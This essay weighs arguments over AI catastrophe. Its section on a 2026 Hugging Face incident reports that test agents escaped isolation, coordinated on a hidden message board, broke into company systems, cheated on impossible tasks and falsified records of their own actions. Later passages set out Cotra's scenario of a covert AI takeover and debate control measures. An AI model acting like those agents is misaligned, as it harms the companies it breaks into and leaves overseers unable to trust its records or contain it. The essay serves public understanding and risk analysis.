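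The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes a similar problem for governments and calls it the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them unprepared or too late to prevent the harm. Unlike Yudkowsky, the report gives weight to the downside of a false alarm. It doesn't say that governments should always act early, and the right choice depends on how soon harm would follow strong evidence.

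### What happened in July

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best test so far of whether people would notice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software. It ran the tests without some of the safeguards in its public products. It meant to isolate the AI agents from one another and from the internet, but they found ways to communicate with one another and to get online. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face and OpenAI.

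Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

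The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about an automated scorer. Many had been given impossible tasks and quickly found a way to cheat by working out the answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Like the models that avoided shutdown to finish their mathematics problems, these agents did not need a will of their own to cause trouble.

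Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

OpenAI's account gives these dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
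| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI's security team starts repairs |
| 8 July | The repaired service is running again, and agents in new tests set up another message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has broken into its systems |
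| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert, and the company begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

Schmidt was right that people would notice. Somebody at OpenAI did in late May, about six weeks before the attack. But the people who handled the outage in July did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant. They treated the outage as an ordinary security problem, fixed it, and let the tests resume. The victim announced the break-in three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert.

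OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors but was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, but it is still strong evidence that the failure was avoidable.

Understanding what had happened took longer than detecting it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, describes how wrong she was at first, when she expected a few agents that had escaped separately and wanted to steal answers. On the second-to-last day, the team discovered that agents had been trying to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool the automated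 scorer, but people were also reading those records.

Outsiders might never have learned most of this. Wijk and colleagues could investigate because OpenAI invited them. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information, and its own response was outside the investigation's scope. They thanked the company for its openness and said they had noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. But they also said they worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some of their wording. They had too many transcripts to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable".

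There had been signs before July, too. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had recently documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. More came to light afterwards. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its agents at four companies and Meta disclosed one. Outside researchers uncovered an attack on RubyGems, a library of shared software, before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved. OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign", which the researchers dispute.

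### A late warning or a security failure

Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and fears it may be the last clear one. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating involved a single agent editing a test or opening a file it should not have seen. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the rest. She writes that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the earlier cases.

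In her scenario, agents start by setting up a hidden operation on an AI company's own computers rather than seizing power directly. She thinks they will probably be capable of this within about six months. They then draw newer models into the operation and weaken the company's security while people hand over more and more of the work. By the time they act openly, governments and armed forces depend on them. People keep supplying the electricity and chips almost until the takeover, so the fully automated economy that Richards and colleagues treat as a checkpoint might not exist until afterward.

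Her figure of 50 percent is an impression, because nobody knows how far there is to go or whether the second half is harder. These agents also had weaknesses that a takeover would expose. They got in each other's way, and hundreds of them spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. Her point about warnings is better supported. The agents left tens of thousands of messages because they were trying to deceive a scorer, not people. Agents trying to avoid human attention would leave less evidence.

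In an October editorial, reprinted in The Korea Times as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, Bloomberg's editors instead argued that the same incidents came less from mysterious new abilities than from flaws in oversight and engineering. Companies can reduce such flaws with known security practices, such as properly isolated test systems and continuous monitoring. The editors urged "prudence more than panic" and asked Congress to require AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents confidentially.

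OpenAI's own findings give them considerable support. When the company repeated this kind of test using the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of a hundred or more. Some agents also recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join it.

But some of the known practices had been in place. OpenAI had tested the isolation of its agents, and they escaped it by using previously unknown flaws. The company also traced part of the behaviour to training, which had rewarded some agents for cheating. Better isolation makes it harder for such a model to do damage, but it doesn't remove the model's tendency to cheat.

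The two readings are compatible, because an accident can result from neglecting ordinary precautions and still be a warning, especially when the people who neglected them were among the best informed in the world. The disagreement is mainly about the next incident, and the facts of this one can't settle it. Two people can accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether to panic, because they started with different estimates of the risk. Suppose such an attack is five times as likely if AI is on course to escape human control as it is if AI isn't. Someone who thought the chance of that was 1 percent should now put it at about 5 percent, and someone who thought it was 30 percent should now put it at about 68 percent.

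This is roughly what Yudkowsky meant by smoke. The Nation describes critics of the industry who dismissed the reports as marketing, even after the independent investigation. Yudkowsky was less accurate about people's fear of looking foolish for raising the danger, because by the autumn of 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were warning about it in public.

### What people did about it

OpenAI did what Schmidt had said people would do. It began stopping the tests on the day of the alert and locked away the model that had led the attack. It then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release, moved staff to safety and security work, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company says this was expensive and delayed its research.

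OpenAI also soon resumed the large run, on 28 August, two days after publishing its report on the attack, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around the restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reports that the company stopped that run and announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. This time a fairly minor incident led to a larger reaction within days, which suggests the company had learned something from July.

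Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. This decision counts against the claim that commercial pressure always wins. A sceptic can reasonably cite it as a warning that worked, since the company found the fault before releasing the model.

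The industry as a whole did less. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on companies to pace the development of the most advanced AI. He worried that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within a year. The Nation points out that most of his proposals were voluntary and that he said little about regulation. Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed. Yet METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably still improving its models at about twice the earlier rate.

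On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House, promising new internal controls, outside audits and more board oversight. The Korea Times calls this a useful start because it establishes that the companies are responsible for the harm they cause. But the accord has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks only its reputation. And if Amodei is right that the danger could be a year away, a law that takes two years to pass would come too late.

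Reacting may also become harder. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who used to find an existential threat from AI implausible, has described changing his mind after thinking about delegation. People give machines authority because the machines are faster or better informed, and the more authority they give away, the harder it is to take back. In July OpenAI could stop its agents with little disruption to anyone outside the company, because the agents were only taking a test. Stopping similar agents would be more disruptive for an organisation that depended on them, like the insurer whose claims staff have left.

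OpenAI has since adopted a rule that deals with some of this. For the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. They don't have to prove that the danger is real, and they shouldn't look foolish for stopping. Yudkowsky was right that such an alarm would not arise by itself, but a company can build one if it decides, before any warning comes, what will set it off and who must respond. No similar rule covers the whole industry, and nobody has the authority to enforce one.

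## The claim that the scenario needs too many assumptions

Someone who doubts that people would react in time can still expect no disaster, because so much has to happen first. Michael Shermer and Alan Winfield both make this argument, and say that people who warn about AI show that each step towards catastrophe is possible, then speak as if the whole sequence were probable. If each of Winfield's five conditions had a 50 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be about 3 percent.

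People do make this mistake. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in relations. The second group gave a probability about three times as high. A break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason, but the extra detail had made the story more convincing.

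### What extinction would take

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer describes working backwards from human extinction. He, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They set aside whether AI would try to kill everyone and asked only whether it could.

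They thought nuclear weapons would probably not be enough. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could. People make more than that weight of plastic each year.

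Vermeer's article lists four conditions, all of which an AI would have to meet to cause human extinction. It would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after the society that maintained it had collapsed. Vermeer nevertheless finds it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all four, perhaps without meaning to.

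His analysis is good evidence that extinction would be very hard to bring about and could not happen by accident. But he considered only outcomes in which everyone dies. That excludes a machine permanently taking control and leaving people alive, which most writers on the subject would call an existential catastrophe. Such a machine would not need to aim for extinction, and it could let people go on running the power stations.

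### Carlsmith's six premises

Vermeer did not put probabilities on his four requirements. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of an AI takeover in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the argument into six premises and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. He considered systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research, and that can make plans and understand what power would do for them. The last two columns show the effect of lowering or raising every estimate by ten percentage points (the last premise can rise only to 100%).

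| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
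| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **1.6%** | **13%** |

Few people could say whether their estimate for any of these premises should be 40 or 50 percent. But adding ten points to every estimate makes the combined probability about two and a half times as large, and subtracting ten cuts it by about two thirds. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report who used the same premises reached combined probabilities from far below 1 percent to more than 77 percent. Carlsmith said in May 2022 that his own estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

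The exercise is more useful for finding out where people disagree. AI has become far more capable since 2021, so the first two premises now look much more likely to be true. But even if both were certain, the overall probability would be just under 10 percent if the other four estimates stayed the same. Arguing for a much higher figure means arguing that safe systems are harder to build than Carlsmith thought, or that people would be worse at containing unsafe ones. In the 2026 incidents, agents sought access that nobody had given them, which is relevant to the fourth premise, though the damage was far less than a trillion dollars.

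### Whether the multiplication is fair

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is an August 2015 article in which the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each stage and multiplied these to get an overall chance of about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than it looked at the start.

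Correlation of this kind can make a large difference. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very hard or fairly easy to control. If it is hard, each of six steps towards disaster has a 90 percent chance, and if it is easy, each has a 30 percent chance. The average chance of each step is 60 percent, and multiplying six of those gives about 5 percent. The correct probability of disaster is about 27 percent, nearly all of it from the case in which AI is hard to control.

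A sceptic can answer that Carlsmith's estimate for each premise already assumes that the earlier premises are true, so correlation is no reason to raise his total unless he estimated badly. The total also can't be higher than the chance of the least likely step, so if that chance is very small, the scenario is very unlikely however correlated the steps are.

Multiplying the probabilities in a chain of assumptions estimates the risk from only one route to catastrophe, so including other routes also raises the total. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is that it would give power to whoever has it and make dangerous technologies easier to create. He thinks many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) includes a route that doesn't require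 superintelligence. In it, Benjamin Boudreaux fears a "slow-moving catastrophe" in which mistrust, inequality and dependence on AI gradually weaken the institutions people need to live well.

If three independent routes to disaster each had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 14 percent. But these routes aren't independent, since two of them need AI far more capable than today's, and they don't all lead to the same outcome. Boudreaux's catastrophe might be terrible without being permanent. A sceptic can fairly ask for evidence for each new route, because adding vague routes inflates the estimated probability, just as adding needless steps to a scenario lowers it.

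The result also depends on how the argument is divided into steps. Someone could divide Carlsmith's first premise into four: enough computing power, enough data, the right methods and enough money. A cautious person might give each an 80 percent chance, which seems generous, but together they multiply to 41 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 65. Reaching 65 percent would require about 90 percent for each. People are reluctant to call anything 90 or 95 percent certain, so a longer list nearly always produces a smaller number. The sceptic can point to the experiment in which forecasters overestimated how likely a story was because they did not consider its parts separately. People make both errors, and can check for them by estimating the whole outcome directly, then step by step, and trying to explain any difference.

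How unlikely the scenario seems also depends on which outcome a person thinks needs explaining. Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right, such as solving alignment in time and getting every leading company to use the solution. Anyone can make either outcome look unlikely by listing its requirements. Soares's argument is convincing only if AI would be dangerous unless people prevented it, which is the subject of Carlsmith's third premise and which the sceptic denies.

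### What a small probability justifies

Axios points out that no scientific method can determine the odds that AI will kill off humanity. Insiders still give their best guess, which they call "p(doom)", but only some of them use "doom" to mean literal extinction. Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cited him in calling for Congress to act.

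The usual argument for acting on a low probability relies on expected value, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A policy that cut the risk of extinction from 5 percent to 4.9 percent would save, on average, eight million of the eight billion people now alive. A government would spend a great deal to save that many people from a disease.

The method has problems when it counts everyone who might ever live. Nick Bostrom has suggested that at least ten million billion people could live on Earth in the future. If so, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion would be worth as much as saving 10,000 lives, and anyone who could imagine a large enough disaster could demand almost any sum to prevent it. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Imagined disasters can also justify opposite policies. Slowing AI down might prevent one disaster but delay an invention that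 would have saved humanity from another, and nobody can say which of two one-in-a-trillion chances is larger.

This is a good objection to worrying about a one-in-a-trillion chance, but not a one-in-twenty chance. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year, and this isn't generally considered fanatical. A sceptic who thinks the risk from AI is 1 percent therefore can't dismiss it as too small to matter. An estimate of one in a trillion would justify dismissing it, but the sceptic would need a strong reason to be that confident.

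Thorstad has a different objection to expected-value arguments. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts their usual assumptions and shows that a higher risk of extinction does not make reducing that risk more valuable. Let *v* be the value of a century of human life and *r* the risk of extinction in this and every future century. If people survive this century, the expected value of their future is *v* ÷ *r*, which is 5*v* at a risk of 20 percent and 50*v* at 2 percent.

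Halving this century's risk from 20 to 10 percent adds ten points to the chance of survival. Survival is worth 5*v* in that case, so the gain is 0.1 × 5*v* = 0.5*v*. Halving the risk from 2 to 1 percent adds only one point, but survival is then worth 50*v*, so the gain is 0.01 × 50*v* = 0.5*v*. The gains are equal because people who survive a very dangerous century go on to face another. If later centuries are more valuable than this one, high estimates of risk weaken the case further. When a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 49,950*v* if the risk is 0.2 percent, but only 4.5*v* if it is 20 percent.

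Pessimists can avoid this result if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one. People who survive this century can then expect a future worth 1,000*v*, and halving this century's risk is worth 100*v*, which is 200 times as much as before. Thorstad calls the idea that the danger is temporary the "time of perils hypothesis" and thinks the evidence for it is weak. It might be true if a well-aligned superintelligence protected people from every later danger, but such protection is at least as speculative as the disaster.

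Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than, for example, reducing poverty, but he does not show that reducing existential risk is unimportant. Half the value of a century of human life is still enormous, and the eight million lives in the earlier example do not depend on what happens in later centuries. People who worry about AI can stop relying on the astronomical numbers and their case will be only slightly weaker.

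### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed sceptical position of the past two years in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument does not depend on multiplying probabilities. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is minor.

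*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between capability and power, and much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests on this distinction. An AI that can find a flaw in a bank's software has a capability, but it gains power only when it has access to the bank. In this view, humans came to dominate the planet through their tools rather than through raw intelligence, and they can decide which tools an AI gets. People can audit it, monitor it, give it only the permissions a task requires, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor are disputing Carlsmith's fifth premise, the step from a system that misbehaves to one that nobody can stop.

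Steven Pinker makes a related objection in an open letter to the blogger Scott Alexander, who answers it in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker argues that intelligence is not a power that can keep growing until it reaches omniscience. Any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is clearly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will keep improving and at some point surpass people. He is right that his argument needs no theory of omniscience. But it doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments, and the need to run them could slow down even a very intelligent machine.

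A better reply to the distinction is that capability can be a way of getting power. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked their way onto the internet, which they had no permission to use. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, lists other ways a machine might turn capability into power, including political persuasion, robots and new weapons. He helped invent the method of training on human preferences and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He thinks the attack went almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not aiming for a complete takeover. Those are very large exceptions, but they concern the agents' goals, and limits on their permissions had already failed to contain them.

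Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change society slowly. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and getting businesses to adopt those products, and each stage has its own delays. A hospital, for example, has to test a new system, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Yascha Mounk that because of these bottlenecks, both the good and the bad effects of AI will take decades.

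*AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's impacts arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson adds that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before doing harm. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt sudden mass unemployment, but it gives much less protection against a cyberattack or an engineered disease.

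They recommend resilience against those dangers, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Society made computer worms manageable through better software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting who could own a computer. For biology, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI. They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, which tries to keep most people from getting powerful AI. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known. By their estimate, publicly available models are only months behind the best.

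They also offer a reasonable rule about the burden of proof. A policy needs a stronger justification if it restricts people because of undemonstrated harms, falls on companies not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By this standard, screening DNA orders needs little proof, while a ban on publishing model weights needs a lot. Vermeer would also reject a shutdown, because people would lose the benefits of AI to avoid a very uncertain disaster, but he recommends safety research even to people who doubt the risk of extinction. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) puts the burden on the other side. The columnist argues that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, possibly huge and hard to contain, and points out that governments already regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power.

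Resilience can't help humanity recover from extinction. It can still help by stopping smaller failures from growing, but only if people prepare in advance, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have been bad at this. If governments don't improve, the argument that resilience makes drastic measures unnecessary is much weaker.

### What the sceptics changed after the incidents

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan revisited their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They concede that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they had paid too little attention to accidents during the development and testing of models. They also concede that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking, because they had underrated how uneven its abilities are.

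Kapoor and Narayanan still think that AI companies should spend additional money on control before alignment. Control means limiting the damage that a badly aligned agent can do. Known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the two now say that control is not a solved problem and will keep up with AI's abilities only if people invest enough in it. This position is more demanding than their claim in 2025 that control required no technical breakthroughs. They remain cautiously optimistic.

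They believe the incidents support their prediction of continuity, which is that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while it is still fairly harmless. The agents were bad at hiding their tracks, they did little serious damage, and the public reaction was fierce. This argument is partly fair, but as Ajeya Cotra points out, agents hiding from people would leave less evidence.

The two camps are also closer than one might expect from their names. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and several of the people behind the takeover scenario agreed that alignment is unsolved. They also agreed that governments should keep AI from running critical systems by itself, require independent audits and prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement. People who disagree completely about superintelligence can therefore support many of the same laws.

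The sceptical thesis, that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, is modest. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call it "a very weak claim" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. In their original essay, they described what they saw as the median outcome and gave no probabilities. A median forecast of slow, manageable change is compatible with a 5 or 10 percent chance of disaster.

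### Speed, scale and direction

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (November 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams tried to set out what good scepticism can still claim. His opponents, whom he affectionately calls "crazy", believe that AI will soon automate its own development, quickly become superintelligent, and transform the world within years. Each of these beliefs is about the direction of change as well as its speed and scale.

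Williams calls his view "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and that machines could in principle match any human ability. He doesn't describe today's models as fancy auto-complete or predict that progress is about to stop. His evidence includes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which a mathematician at Anthropic announced that month after working with Claude. Williams says others have independently verified the proof, although Common Dreams still called it unverified.

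He remains sceptical partly because of what he calls priors, the expectations a person should have before seeing the particular evidence. Very strange things rarely happen, so a prediction of the fastest transformation in history needs very good evidence. But he knows of no decisive argument against his opponents. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly, that superintelligence will be patchier and weaker, and that society will change more gradually, not that AI will develop in a different direction.

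How fast and how far AI improves can affect whether it causes a catastrophe. If AI becomes somewhat better than people at most mental work but still depends on them for experiments, electricity and permission, it may never be able to take over, even though the people who predicted superintelligence were right about the direction of progress. Slower progress would also give people more time to find and fix dangerous faults. The sceptic in Williams's essay therefore has more left to argue for than its title suggests.

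But Williams is right that sceptics who lack a decisive argument must allow that they could be wrong, and this affects what they should support. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about 50 percent if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Suppose a sceptic is 90 percent sure that AI will remain a normal technology, with no chance of a takeover, and thinks Christiano's figure is about right in the other 10 percent of cases. That sceptic's overall estimate is about 5 percent, the same as Carlsmith's in 2021.

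## The claim that the concern diverts attention from present harms

Even a 5 percent chance of disaster justifies some effort, but time and money spent on preventing it can't also go to other problems. The distraction argument is based on this tradeoff. In the formula at the start, *c* is the good that the same effort would do elsewhere.

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann made the argument about nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, which some promoters expected to give people longer lives and stronger minds. Nordmann objected to reasoning that starts with "if this technology existed", moves to what people must do about it now, and drops the "if". For example, if doctors could ever stop people from ageing, withholding the treatment might be as bad as murder. That hypothetical is fair, but it becomes a trick when somebody concludes that anyone who doubts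 today's research on ageing is an accomplice to murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource and thought people were wasting it on "incredible futures". He also distrusted extrapolation. In 2002 patients using brain-computer interfaces could send 2 bits a minute to a computer, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the notes of one workshop, at this rate they might match the speed of natural speech by 2020. The extrapolation was careless, as Nordmann said, but it wasn't far wrong. Patients did not reach that speed by 2020, but in 2023 two American teams reported that paralysed patients with implants had communicated at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation.

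Nordmann made an exception for global warming, because people had first checked that the trend was real and had then looked for ways to slow it. AI failed this test in 2007. Nick Bostrom had argued that nobody could rule out human-level AI by 2050, so people should consider what would happen if it existed. Nordmann replied, correctly, that uncertainty is not evidence. But a technology that fails his test can pass it later. Experts' forecasts now imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, and AI agents have already broken into real companies. An AI takeover is still hypothetical, but it takes much less speculation to imagine one than it did in 2007.

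The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that nobody can decide which concerns deserve attention without speculating. Ranking the toxicity of nanoparticles above the ethics of brain implants requires guessing how much harm each will do and how much of it people could prevent by thinking early. If ethicists refused to speculate, scientists would have no ethical guidance on where their work was leading. Roache thought attention should go where it does the most good, which could include an unlikely event if it would be bad enough.

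Her reply refutes the case for banning speculation, but people can still speculate too much. Grunwald, who writes on the ethics of technology, accepts speculation about future technologies as long as people make clear how much anyone knows about them. He would classify it as exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics.

### The harms that critics name

In June 2016, Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, argued in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem* that worry about superintelligence was a distraction from the sexism, racism and other discrimination that developers were building into software. She pointed out that a system trained mostly on photos of white people has more trouble recognising everyone else. She also described an investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, into software that predicts which criminals will reoffend. The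 software was twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as high-risk, and twice as likely to wrongly flag white defendants as low-risk. The company that made it kept its formulas secret, so nobody outside the company could tell why.

Crawford suggested that affluent white men might see a superintelligent predator as the biggest threat because they faced few others. In a passage that Boing Boing quotes, she wrote that for people who already face bias, "the threats are here". That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued more narrowly in *There is a blind spot in AI research* that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use.

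Other critics have named different harms. When Elon Musk warned American governors about existential risk in 2017, the philosopher Don Howard replied that autonomous weapons, predictive policing, unemployment and surveillance were much more important. After Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) combined the distraction argument with the science-fiction charge, urging people to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems.

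The most detailed list came in reply to the pause letter of March 2023. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors published a statement through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), three days after the letter appeared. They wrote that it addressed none of these harms:

- Companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a few.
- Synthetic media, such as machine-made text and images, reproduce oppression and damage the sources people rely on for information.
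- Power is concentrated in a few hands, which makes inequality worse.

The statement also listed the people affected, including immigrants facing "digital border walls", women forced to wear specific clothing, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work had been taken by companies, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills.

That June, an editorial in Nature told people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

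These harms would matter even if extinction were likely, and people who fear an AI takeover also worry about some of them, such as autonomous weapons and concentrated power. To show that this fear is a distraction, critics need evidence that concern about the future makes present harms worse or slower to fix. It could do so if the public came to care less about present harms, if money and staff moved away from them, or if lawmakers neglected them. Each could happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

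### What the public worries about

The best evidence on the public comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

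Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average ratings. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi report no such result for that study.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
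| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, and in the first study they also raised concern about immediate harms. Only these three results (0.28, 0.25 and 0.18) remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

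The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics, and it just missed the usual threshold for significance. The effect is plausible, because discrimination may seem less important to someone who has just read about extinction. But the larger third study did not replicate it. That study's published figures imply a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the true effect, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42.

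People in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, regardless of what they had read. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that Hoes announced the finding with a reference to "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had was probably against people who fear extinction.

Reading five headlines once is very different from following the news for years. The ratings in the table also don't measure competition for scarce resources, which is the distraction argument's concern. A person can give both risks a higher score, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar twice. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

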